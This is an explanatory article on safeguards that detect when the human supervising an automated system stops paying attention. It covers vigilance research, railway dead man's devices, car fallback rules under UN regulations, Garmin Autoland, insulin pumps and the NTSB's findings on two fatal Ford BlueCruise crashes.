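# AI systems that pause, hand back control or call for help when their human overseer stops paying attention

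## What an attention safeguard is and why it exists

An attention safeguard checks whether the person supervising an automated system is still following it, and acts if they are not. The most familiar example comes from partially automated cars, which steer and control their own speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. A driver on a motorway might look down at a phone. After a few seconds, a camera near the steering wheel detects that the driver has looked away from the road, and a light comes on in the instrument panel. If the driver does not look up, the car sounds a chime, then a louder one, and then perhaps tugs on the seat belt. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop.

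Not every car takes that last step. Under the United Nations steering regulation that applied to British cars in 2023, the steering assistance simply switched off if the driver ignored every warning. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, warned that this may leave neither the driver nor the system in control for a time.

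Every such safeguard has four parts. The engagement signal is observable behaviour, such as gaze, a hand on the wheel or a pressed button, from which the system infers that the overseer (the driver, pilot, clinician, remote operator or reviewer of an AI agent) is following events and could step in. The escalation ladder is the sequence of responses to a lapse, starting with a mild reminder. The fallback is what the system does if nobody answers. The fourth part is a rule for when the person may use the automation again. Designers need to choose the fallback first, because the time available for warnings depends on what the system can safely do when they run out. The sections below follow the design order, covering the fallback, the signal, the ladder, and then the return of control and the penalties for repeated lapses.

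Research going back to the 1940s suggests that drivers do not pay more attention to the road when they have less to do, though one might expect them to. This is why they may need an attention safeguard.

### Why people drift away from reliable machines

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolled the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. Despite long training and good reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

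Mackworth's Clock Test reduced monitoring to a simple task. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one equal step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report each skip. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, most of the decline came even earlier. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 review in which it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

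Designers can learn as much from what restored performance as from what eroded it. After a half-hour break, performance recovered fully. In another version of the experiment, participants waited for a telephone message while they watched. It came after an hour and told them to try harder, and detections rose sharply. Telling people to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement after the message to the interruption rather than the instruction to try harder. If they are right, a well-timed warning should help a driver more than an instruction in the owner's manual to pay attention.

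Researchers almost all agree that detection declines, but they disagree about why. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether they have perceived something, separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from a non-signal) from their criterion (how sure they must be before they report one). In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact, because when observers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, that number has no room to fall, and a stricter criterion then looks like a loss of sensitivity. More recent analyses suggest that lapses, in which the observer stops attending to the display altogether, may also contribute.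 Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and artefacts explain some of the older results but think it goes too far to dismiss sensitivity loss everywhere.

The cause of a lapse in attention affects whether a safeguard can detect it. A sensor can pick up a driver looking away or nodding off, but it may miss a driver who keeps watching the road and has become slower to judge that something is wrong.

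One explanation for the stricter criterion also applies to automation. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, in which people seemed to overestimate how often signals would come at the start of a watch, then adjust their responses down towards the true rate. Mackworth's clock produced 36 signals an hour, while a good driving system may run for many hours without needing its driver. Since rarer signals also lower detection in the laboratory, a more reliable machine could be expected to have a less watchful overseer, because the overseer has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds a problem. This is complacency, which Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) lists among the standing problems of takeover. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which even professional pilots missed problems the automation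 had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, with error rates of around 55 percent, although the information needed to catch the error was available.

Watching a blank clock face is not much like driving on a motorway, though, and laboratory results are mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with between 6 and 36 signal sources in which performance declined only slightly or not at all over several hours, although people still missed plenty of signals. The evidence from real cars therefore carries more weight. Carsten and colleagues found that attention to the road falls under partial automation even when drivers have no other task. In one study they reviewed, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist on real roads handled their phones more than when driving manually, and more of them took their hands off the wheel the longer they used the system. Most of this work comes from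 outside Britain, much of it from the United States, and Carsten and colleagues cautioned that British drivers might behave better.

People who monitor automation can get bored, and they can also lose the skills they need to take over from it. The classic statement of this second problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who wrote mainly about process plants. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have only a novice's skills when something goes wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. (*The oversight paradox* makes the same case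 about people who review the work of AI systems.) Giving operators busywork does little to keep them attentive. Plants had tried making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

Bainbridge also described what human-factors researchers now call situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator in control of a plant has predictions and half-made decisions in mind, and these take time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has to act on the little they can see. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a phone when a chime sounds may have their hands back on the wheel before they know where the vehicles around them are.

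Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation* (2017), written after a career at the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved despite decades of research and accident investigations. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies but apply them to her own field. They argue that human-factors engineering has treated people as faulty components to be corrected by training, procedures and more automation, when people's ability to improvise keeps badly specified systems running. They point to evidence that breaking the rules can be safer than following them in situations the rule-writers did not foresee. This is a fair warning against safeguards that reward correct posture and ignore whether the person understands what is happening, but it has less force against safeguards for a driver who has fainted.

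### From the dead man's handle to the vigilance device

Railways had safeguards against drivers fainting long before automated driving existed. Steam locomotives needed a fireman as well as a driver, but drivers worked alone on the electric trains that arrived at the end of the 19th century. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* describes the remedy, a flat knob on top of the controller handle, resting on a spring so weak that the driver's hand held it down without effort. If the hand came off for any reason, the current cut out and the brakes went on. Pressure on the knob was the signal that the driver was conscious, and losing it triggered the fallback with no intermediate steps.

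Pedal pressure turned out to be a poor measure of whether a driver was alert. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and kept accelerating under full power until it overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall* found a high probability that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after departure. The train had a dead man's pedal, but it did not trip. Investigators measured the pedals on this train and others of its type and found that setting one took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but it then stayed down until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons. In a simulator, volunteers of the driver's height and weight who pretended to be unconscious could hold the pedal down without trying, and in one cross-legged posture a single foot was enough.

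The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, described the same weakness in another inquiry. The weight of the lower leg can hold a pedal in place whether or not the driver is conscious. Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose. The Waterfall investigators heard that drivers wedged it with the stick of a signal flag, and found matching wear marks in all 29 other carriages they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them.

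A vigilance device requires the driver to change their input to a control instead of applying a steady force. Railway Gazette's *Space-Interval Driver's Vigilance Device* (1955) described a version that measured distance travelled, at a time when versions that measured time were already more common. According to Rail Cargo Group's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*, drivers on one present-day operator's locomotives stand on a pedal and must briefly release it every 30 seconds, which a slumped leg cannot do. The usual cycle, according to the NSW Ministry of Transport, is a wait, a light, a sound and then the brakes, which forms an escalation ladder.

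A study for the official inquiry into the Waterfall train accident concluded that vigilance control would have saved the train. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and a signal further down the line, which was long enough for one existing type of device to complete its cycle and apply the brakes. The investigators still declined to call vigilance control a reliable substitute for the dead man's pedal, because on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the cycle ended. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, gives a typical British figure of 60 seconds before the device registers the driver as inactive. At 125 miles per hour, a train travels more than three kilometres in that time.

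A deeper weakness is that pressing the button easily becomes "a routine gesture", as Mok notes. Like Bainbridge's log-keeper, a driver can do it on schedule while thinking about something else. Neither device reliably catches a microsleep, which lasts a few seconds. Leach's *High tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers* points out that the sleeper may never know it happened. In 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h bend at 73 km/h and derailed, killing seven people. Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents* reports the official finding that the driver had probably lost awareness, possibly in a microsleep. The tram had a dead man's device, and according to Mok the driver's hand was still pressing down on the controller as the tram approached the junction.

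A dead man's handle detects when a hand or foot has let go, and a vigilance device detects when a person can no longer respond. Carsten and colleagues note that railway systems confirm that a driver is responsive, but not that the driver is paying attention.

### Distracted, incapacitated or absent

How much that gap matters in a car depends on what the driver has agreed to do. SAE, the engineering body whose scale of driving automation most regulators use, draws the important boundary between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible for safety and must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the system takes over that responsibility while it is operating, and the driver must be ready to resume control on request. Reading a message is therefore a lapse at Level 2 but may be acceptable at Level 3, as long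 as the driver is awake and in the seat when the request comes. Carsten and colleagues suggest that railway-style prompts could help confirm readiness at Level 3, but they expect the prompts to annoy drivers and pull their attention off the road at Level 2.

Lapses also differ in what can be done about them. An example of the mildest kind occurred on a freight train in New Zealand on 2 August 2024. The driver sent a text message on a personal phone while under way and missed a radio conversation about a maintenance vehicle coming towards the train on the same line. The driver had checked the day's bulletin and a tracking app before setting off and expected to meet nobody. According to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Rail inquiry RO-2024-104* (2026), the driver then misread the signals as clear and passed two of them at stop. Train control radioed the driver to stop the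 train, and no one was hurt. The driver was distracted but entirely able to act, and needed an early interruption that was hard to miss. An emergency stop as the first response would have been excessive, and on a busy road it could itself cause a crash.

No interruption would have helped the driver at Waterfall. Once a person is incapacitated, further warnings only waste time and distance, and handing back control is the worst thing the system could do. It has to make the situation safe by itself and, if it can, call for medical help.

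An overseer may be healthy but absent, having left the driver's seat or the remote operator's desk, or gone home while an AI agent keeps working. A chime there won't reach them, so the system has to send its warning to wherever they are, find someone else, or stop and wait. Waiting does little harm if the system is working on a spreadsheet, but it is dangerous if the system is flying an aircraft.

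A safeguard can seldom distinguish these three cases at first, because a hand missing from the wheel looks the same in all of them. Warnings therefore work partly as a test. An answer shows that the driver is able to respond, while each unanswered warning makes the more serious explanations more likely. Mok's five-point scale of driver readiness puts a sleeping driver at the same lowest level as a dead one, although an alarm may wake the sleeper. Mok estimates that the current British system takes about 30 seconds to wake a driver who responds to a beep, and about 65 seconds to act on one who does not.

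## Choosing what the system does when nobody responds

How long a car should keep warning its driver depends on its fallback, so a designer who sets the warning time before choosing the fallback is guessing. If the car can steer itself onto the hard shoulder, a needless stop delays the driver by a few minutes, so the car can pull over while the driver is still quite likely to be fine. If it can only brake in its own lane, a needless stop leaves it stationary in front of fast traffic. It therefore needs stronger evidence that the driver won't respond, which means warning for longer, possibly with nobody watching the road.

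*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) works backwards from the fallback in this way. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, without the driver watching the road. If the automated stretch ends at a particular exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. Unless something has failed badly, the fallback cannot begin until 10 seconds after the request, and the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 while braking, so it must make the request at least 520 metres before the exit. If the designer has the car brake half as hard, the distance grows to nearly 690 metres.

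### Five possible fallbacks

Handback needs the least engineering. The system switches itself off and leaves the controls to whoever is there, as the rules for British cars allowed in 2023. But it does this after several unanswered warnings, when a person is least likely to take over. Even drivers who are awake struggle with sudden handovers. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021), in *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission, concluded that drivers using a handheld device may need 15 seconds to react safely, and that people are likely to drive worse just after taking over.

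A system can also continue with reduced function. A car might slow down, hold its lane and avoid overtaking. This suits a short lapse, since the driver can look up and carry on. Regulation 157 requires something similar while a takeover request is pending, when the car may slow down but must normally keep driving. If the driver has fainted, though, continuing only postpones the problem until the car reaches a situation it cannot handle.

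Stopping in place takes little more than working brakes. It is usually the right choice on a railway, because the signals hold back any following train. It is riskier on a motorway, where following drivers have to see for themselves that the car ahead has stopped.

Moving somewhere safer before stopping avoids much of that danger, but the car needs a gap in the traffic, somewhere to stop, and sensors that cover the road behind and beside it. If any of these might be missing, the system also needs a simpler fallback.

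The remaining option is to pass control to another person, such as a co-pilot or a remote operator, who may be able to handle situations that the machine cannot. But that person needs time to work out what is happening and may not answer either, so the system must use one of the other four fallbacks in the meantime.

How the five options rank depends on the system and what it is doing. A train can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. An AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

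### Comparing the options by expected loss

A designer can compare fallbacks by asking how much harm each would do if the overseer is absent and how much if the overseer is present. "Absent" here covers anyone who cannot take over, including a driver who is in the seat but unconscious. If *p* is the probability that the overseer is absent, then:

loss of an action = *p* × loss if absent + (1 − *p*) × loss if present

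The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. The table shows the expected loss of each action for a car on a motorway, in invented units. It omits passing control to another person because the loss from doing so depends mostly on which other fallback the car uses while it waits.

| Action | Loss if absent | Loss if present | Expected loss at *p* = 0.05 | Expected loss at *p* = 0.8 |
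|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand back control | 100 | 1 | 5.95 | 80.2 |
| Continue with reduced function | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Stop in lane | 15 | 10 | 10.25 | 14 |
| Reach the shoulder and stop | 4 | 6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

At *p* = 0.05, when the driver has probably just glanced away, continuing is best, with an expected loss of 1.5. At *p* = 0.8, pulling onto the shoulder is best, at 4.4, and handback is by far the worst, at 80.2. The best choice changes from continuing to pulling over at a *p* of about 0.19, when the driver is still more than four times as likely to be present as absent. The change comes this early because, with these numbers, a needless trip to the shoulder has a loss of 6, while driving on with nobody in charge has a loss of 30.

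If the road has no shoulder, the car must either continue or stop in its lane, and stopping is better only when *p* exceeds 0.4. A car without a shoulder should therefore wait for stronger evidence from unanswered warnings. Suppose *p* starts at 0.05, a driver who is present misses any given warning 30 percent of the time, and an absent driver misses all of them. By Bayes' rule, *p* rises to about 0.15 after one unanswered warning, 0.37 after two and 0.66 after three. A car that can reach a shoulder should act after the second unanswered warning, and a car that cannot should act after the third.

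That calculation assumes that the warnings are independent tests, which is doubtful. A driver absorbed in a film may miss three identical chimes for the same reason. If so, the third chime adds little evidence, and a tug on the seat belt would probably add more.

Real losses are also much harder to estimate than invented ones. They change with speed, traffic and visibility, and many of them fall on other road users. Even so, some conclusions do not depend on *p*. In the table, handback is worse than continuing whether the driver is present or absent, so no estimate of the driver's state could justify it. Stopping in lane is likewise worse than reaching the shoulder in both cases, and makes sense only when the shoulder is out of reach. A designer with no good estimate of *p* can still discard any option that is worse than another in both cases. The ranking does depend on the situation, though,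 since handback in a parked car adds almost no risk.

### What the rules require of cars

In the UN rules, the fallback for partially automated cars is the Risk Mitigation Function, which a 2021 amendment added to Regulation 79, the UN's steering regulation. *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, defines it as an emergency function that can steer the car for a limited time to bring it to a safe stop if the driver becomes unresponsive.

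Carmakers were already selling such systems. Their international association, OICA, warned that a new version of the regulation would leave no way to approve them, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021). When Norway's delegate asked about risks, OICA replied that it knew of no crash or critical situation that these systems had caused. This is only mildly reassuring, because the systems rarely act and a police report might not mention them when they do. Germany's delegate would support a function that kept the vehicle in its lane but had doubts about automatic lane changes. She asked whether the rules should allow them for every type of vehicle on every type of road, and how they would affect pedestrians. OICA answered that the safety assessment required by the regulation would clarify these points. The amendment passed by seven votes to none, with 27 abstentions (GlobalAutoRegs,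 2021).

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), made the function compulsory for a newer class of partially automated cars. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin its emergency response within 10 seconds of the first escalated warning. This closes the gap in control that Carsten and colleagues had worried about. Some of these cars can also propose a lane change and carry it out once the driver confirms. On a motorway, such a car must also be able to change lanes during the emergency stop, moving towards a slower or emergency lane where it can do so safely.

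Testers may still find it hard to tell when the function has started. In November 2025 France proposed requiring manufacturers to provide an objective way to identify that moment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). Testers could then check whether the warnings and hazard lights came on when they should.

In cars with Level 3 automation, the equivalent fallback is what United Nations Regulation 157 calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car starts it after an unanswered takeover request, or immediately after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and stops in the lowest-risk place it can reach, given the traffic, the weather and any faults. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its current lane. The car stays where it stopped until somebody moves it manually.

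The regulation sets looser limits on lane changes during this manoeuvre than in normal driving. Ordinarily the car should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and it must leave a gap equal to the distance it travels in one second. In the emergency version the braking limit rises to 3.7, and the gap can shrink to half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder. In effect, the drafters accepted a riskier lane change to avoid stopping the car in traffic.

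They also made the permitted speed depend on the fallback. A system that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre may not operate above 60 km/h, however well it drives otherwise.

A draft test protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), the European body that rates car safety, allowed a car whose driver was unresponsive to stop in its original lane, as well as in a slower lane, on the hard shoulder or in an emergency area. It also accepted a car that slowed to under 10 km/h without stopping. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) has since replaced that draft.

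### Landing an aircraft by itself

An aircraft's fallback has to do much more than a car's, because if the pilot collapses, the aircraft still has to land safely. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland for small aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport, flies there, radios what it is about to do, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

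Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely.

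Both pilots were conscious throughout and could have taken over, but they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had gone. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it, ready to fly manually if it malfunctioned. One reason he gave was that Garmin's emergency systems are all-or-nothing, so presumably the pilots could not have kept part of the help while doing the rest themselves.

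Meanwhile, Autoland was announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. Loss of pressure at that height is a good reason to suspect incapacitation, because people without oxygen can become confused within minutes, but the broadcast stated it as fact. Another pilot in the area heard one of the crew report the loss of pressure, speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask. But the tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft with no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported a brief Federal Aviation Administration statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency autoland system had been activated.

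Under the expected-loss rule, the system acted as if the overseers were absent when they were present, and the loss was small. The airport closed for a while and controllers were misinformed about the crew's condition, but the aircraft landed undamaged and the pilots had one less thing to manage. It is reasonable for a fallback this good to start on fairly weak evidence. A broadcast of "no pilot response" would have been more accurate than "pilot incapacitation" and just as effective at clearing the runway.

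The flight is good evidence that the system can choose an airport and land in poor conditions, but weaker evidence about the case Autoland was built for, in which nobody aboard can step in if it goes wrong. Most of the information about the flight comes from the operator, which had an interest in defending its pilots' decision.

### Reverting to a basic mode

Neither stopping an insulin pump nor leaving it to run unchecked is safe for long. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and pumps supply a fast-acting kind that wears off within hours. If the pump stops, the wearer can become dangerously ill the same day. If it delivers too much while blood glucose is falling, the wearer can lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system adjusts the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. It still relies on the wearer to respond when something looks wrong,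 but the wearer is asleep for about a third of the time.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, steps down in stages when the wearer does not respond. If the sensor readings look unreliable, or the pump has been delivering at its upper or lower limit for too long, the device prompts the wearer for a finger-prick blood glucose reading. If the wearer does not provide one, the pump switches to a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes. After that, it leaves automatic mode and delivers background doses that the wearer and their clinician programmed in advance.

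Switching a pump to its basic mode is a kind of handback, but a much safer one than in a car. The wearer chose the preset doses earlier, while awake and with advice, so the basic mode needs no minute-to-minute decisions. People with diabetes used pumps this way for decades before automation. A car has no equivalent, since nobody can program the next ten minutes of steering in advance. However, the preset doses do not adjust on their own when glucose rises or falls, so a wearer who sleeps through the switch loses the protection that automation provided.

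If glucose fell below a set level and the wearer did not answer the alarm, some earlier Medtronic pumps stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours and then resumed automatically. Waiting for an unconscious wearer to restart the pump could have caused a second emergency, because going without insulin gets more dangerous by the hour. Regulation 157 requires the opposite for cars, which must not drive off again without manual input. A car that set off again with an unconscious driver would bring back the danger it had just ended by stopping.

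### When the fallback does the harm

A car that stops in a live lane may protect its driver from one crash, but it puts its driver and other road users at risk of another. A driver approaching from behind at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 125 metres to stop. This is easy on a straight, empty road, but a driver following a lorry that swerves out of the lane at the last moment may see the stopped car much too late. Hazard lights and gradual braking help while the car is slowing, but once it has stopped, the danger lasts until someone moves it or closes the lane.

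Moving to the shoulder reduces that exposure but is harder for the car to do. According to EVKX's *Unresponsive Driver Assist*, a guide on an electric-car website, the car needs reliable perception, a usable shoulder and the authority to perform a more complex manoeuvre. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in normal driving, because the person who would usually catch them has stopped responding.

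The best-known case of a car doing harm by pulling over happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's software had misread the impact as a collision from the side. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because it could make the cars pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

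An attention safeguard may use the same manoeuvre as the Cruise taxi, which pulled over after a collision. Pulling over is safer than stopping only if the car's path is clear. The taxi had no driver to monitor, so the case is not evidence of how well a car can detect distraction or how long it should wait.

The invented units can show roughly how unlikely it must be that somebody is under the car before moving is the better choice. A driverless car corresponds to *p* = 1, where reaching the shoulder counts as 4 units of harm and stopping in lane counts as 15, so moving is better by 11 units. If dragging a person counts as 1,000 units, a chance of just over 1 percent that somebody is under the car cancels that advantage. When a driver has fainted on a clear motorway, the chance is far smaller, and the shoulder remains the better choice. After an impact that the software cannot explain, there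 are no good grounds for assuming that the chance is below 1 percent, so the car should stay where it is, keep its hazard lights on and call for someone who can look underneath.

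## Measuring whether the person is still engaged

The expected-loss rule requires an estimate of the probability that nobody can take over, which a machine has to make from behaviour it can measure. A car can measure the force or touch of hands on the steering wheel, the position of the driver's head, eyes and eyelids, and the driver's reply to a prompt. But a driver can hold the wheel, face the road with open eyes and answer every prompt while thinking about something else.

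### What each sensor records

Many cars already measure steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, because their power steering depends on it. Carmakers can therefore use it to check for hands at little extra cost. On a straight road, though, a careful driver may hold the wheel so lightly that the car warns them to put their hands back, while a driver reading a message may lean on it hard enough to avoid a warning. Touch sensors in the rim prevent these false warnings by responding to a light grip, but they can't detect when a driver holding the wheel is looking away from the road.

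A camera can measure attention more directly. The simplest measure is head pose, the direction in which the face points. This works even when the eyes are hard to see, but it misses a driver who faces forward and lowers only their eyes to a phone. Gaze tracking follows the eyes and assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the centre screen. Eyelid closure mainly indicates sleepiness and can miss distraction, because a distracted driver's eyes are often wide open. To avoid mistaking a blink for sleepiness, the software usually measures how much of the last minute or so the eyes were nearly shut, but a microsleep may be over before that figure rises.

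Railways found with the vigilance device that a reply to a prompt shows only that somebody could press a button. Similarly, a click on an AI agent's approval prompt shows only that somebody clicked.

Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, monitors both the wheel and the driver's eyes, so the two methods can be compared within one car. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the system works in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. In one mode, the driver must keep their hands on the wheel, and the first warning about hands comes after 15 seconds without steering force. In the hands-free mode, which is available only on mapped motorways, a camera on the steering column triggers a warning after the driver looks away for 5 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 470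 metres in 15 seconds and 160 metres in 5.

The NTSB considers this combination better than steering torque alone, which other carmakers had relied on and the NTSB had urged them to replace. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla driver had been playing a game on his phone while the car steered. Even a perfect gaze tracker would not identify drivers who notice a hazard ahead and still expect the car to deal with it, a problem described in work by Victor and colleagues that the report cites.

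### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mach-E out of San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. A car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds.

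BlueCruise warned the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before it, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds without a break. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road for a total of 1 second, in three glances, and otherwise at the screen, for no more than 1.6 seconds at a time. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The monitor classed him as attentive throughout those 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further warning.

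The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E, also in hands-free mode, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph zone. Both other drivers died. The monitor had warned her once, 26 seconds before the impact. For the last 5 seconds, it recorded her gaze as being on the windscreen, with high confidence.

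Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because at that speed the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but it would act only at the highest confidence level. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and at the lowest confidence level. The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision systems could handle, so only an attentive driver could have prevented either crash.

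Monitoring was not the only problem. The NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. Speeding also gave her less time to react. With a clear view, she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at her actual speed and nearly 8 at the limit. A car ahead of her had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have blocked her view for part of that time. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the Ford's systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or soften the impact.

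In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The driver of the stationary Honda probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3, which may be why the car was there.

BlueCruise's camera could not have flagged the Philadelphia driver's impairment, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from uneven steering, but it works only when the driver, rather than BlueCruise, is steering.

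In its statements of probable cause, the NTSB blamed both crashes on the drivers' distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also on alcohol. The contributing factors it listed were the car's failure to detect the Honda in San Antonio, and speeding and Ford's weak link between BlueCruise and speed control in Philadelphia. It included the flaws in driver monitoring in its findings but not in the probable causes. That seems fair because, although a better monitor would have given both drivers another chance to look up, a drunk driver might still not have reacted in time.

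### How a glance and a phone passed for attention

Ford's distraction timer counted continuous time looking away. It triggered a warning at 5 seconds, but a 0.2-second look at the road reset it to zero. In the last seconds before the San Antonio crash, the count reached 1.4 seconds, then 1.6, then 1.0. A driver could in principle look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this for an hour without a warning, looking away 96 percent of the time.

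Such a short look is of little use for finding a hazard, especially when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57 percent of hazards that were sudden and obvious. The NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, in which hazards appeared just as drivers looked back at the road. After looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and never crashed. After looking inside for more than 1.6 seconds, they took an average of 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. Those drivers were steering for themselves, and people supervising automation may well do worse.

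Each of the San Antonio driver's three looks at the screen was shorter than the 2 seconds that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, recommends as a maximum when carmakers design in-car devices. The pattern was dangerous, but the timer kept no record of previous looks.

The Philadelphia monitor failed in a different way. Two seconds before the impact, its camera saved a picture of the driver sitting upright with both eyes open. At the top of the frame, her left hand held a dark object with straight and curved edges, which investigators thought was probably a phone. They never obtained the phone, and records showed no call or text at that moment, but those records would not show use of other apps.

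The NTSB tested whether a phone held there could fool the monitor at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, on 21 November 2024 (Appendix C of its report). Investigators parked another 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the steering column and a volunteer's posture until the camera's view matched the crash image. The volunteer held a phone upright, then sideways, then held no phone. Each time, he looked at marks on the lower part of the windscreen and just below it, and at either the phone or the top of the steering wheel.

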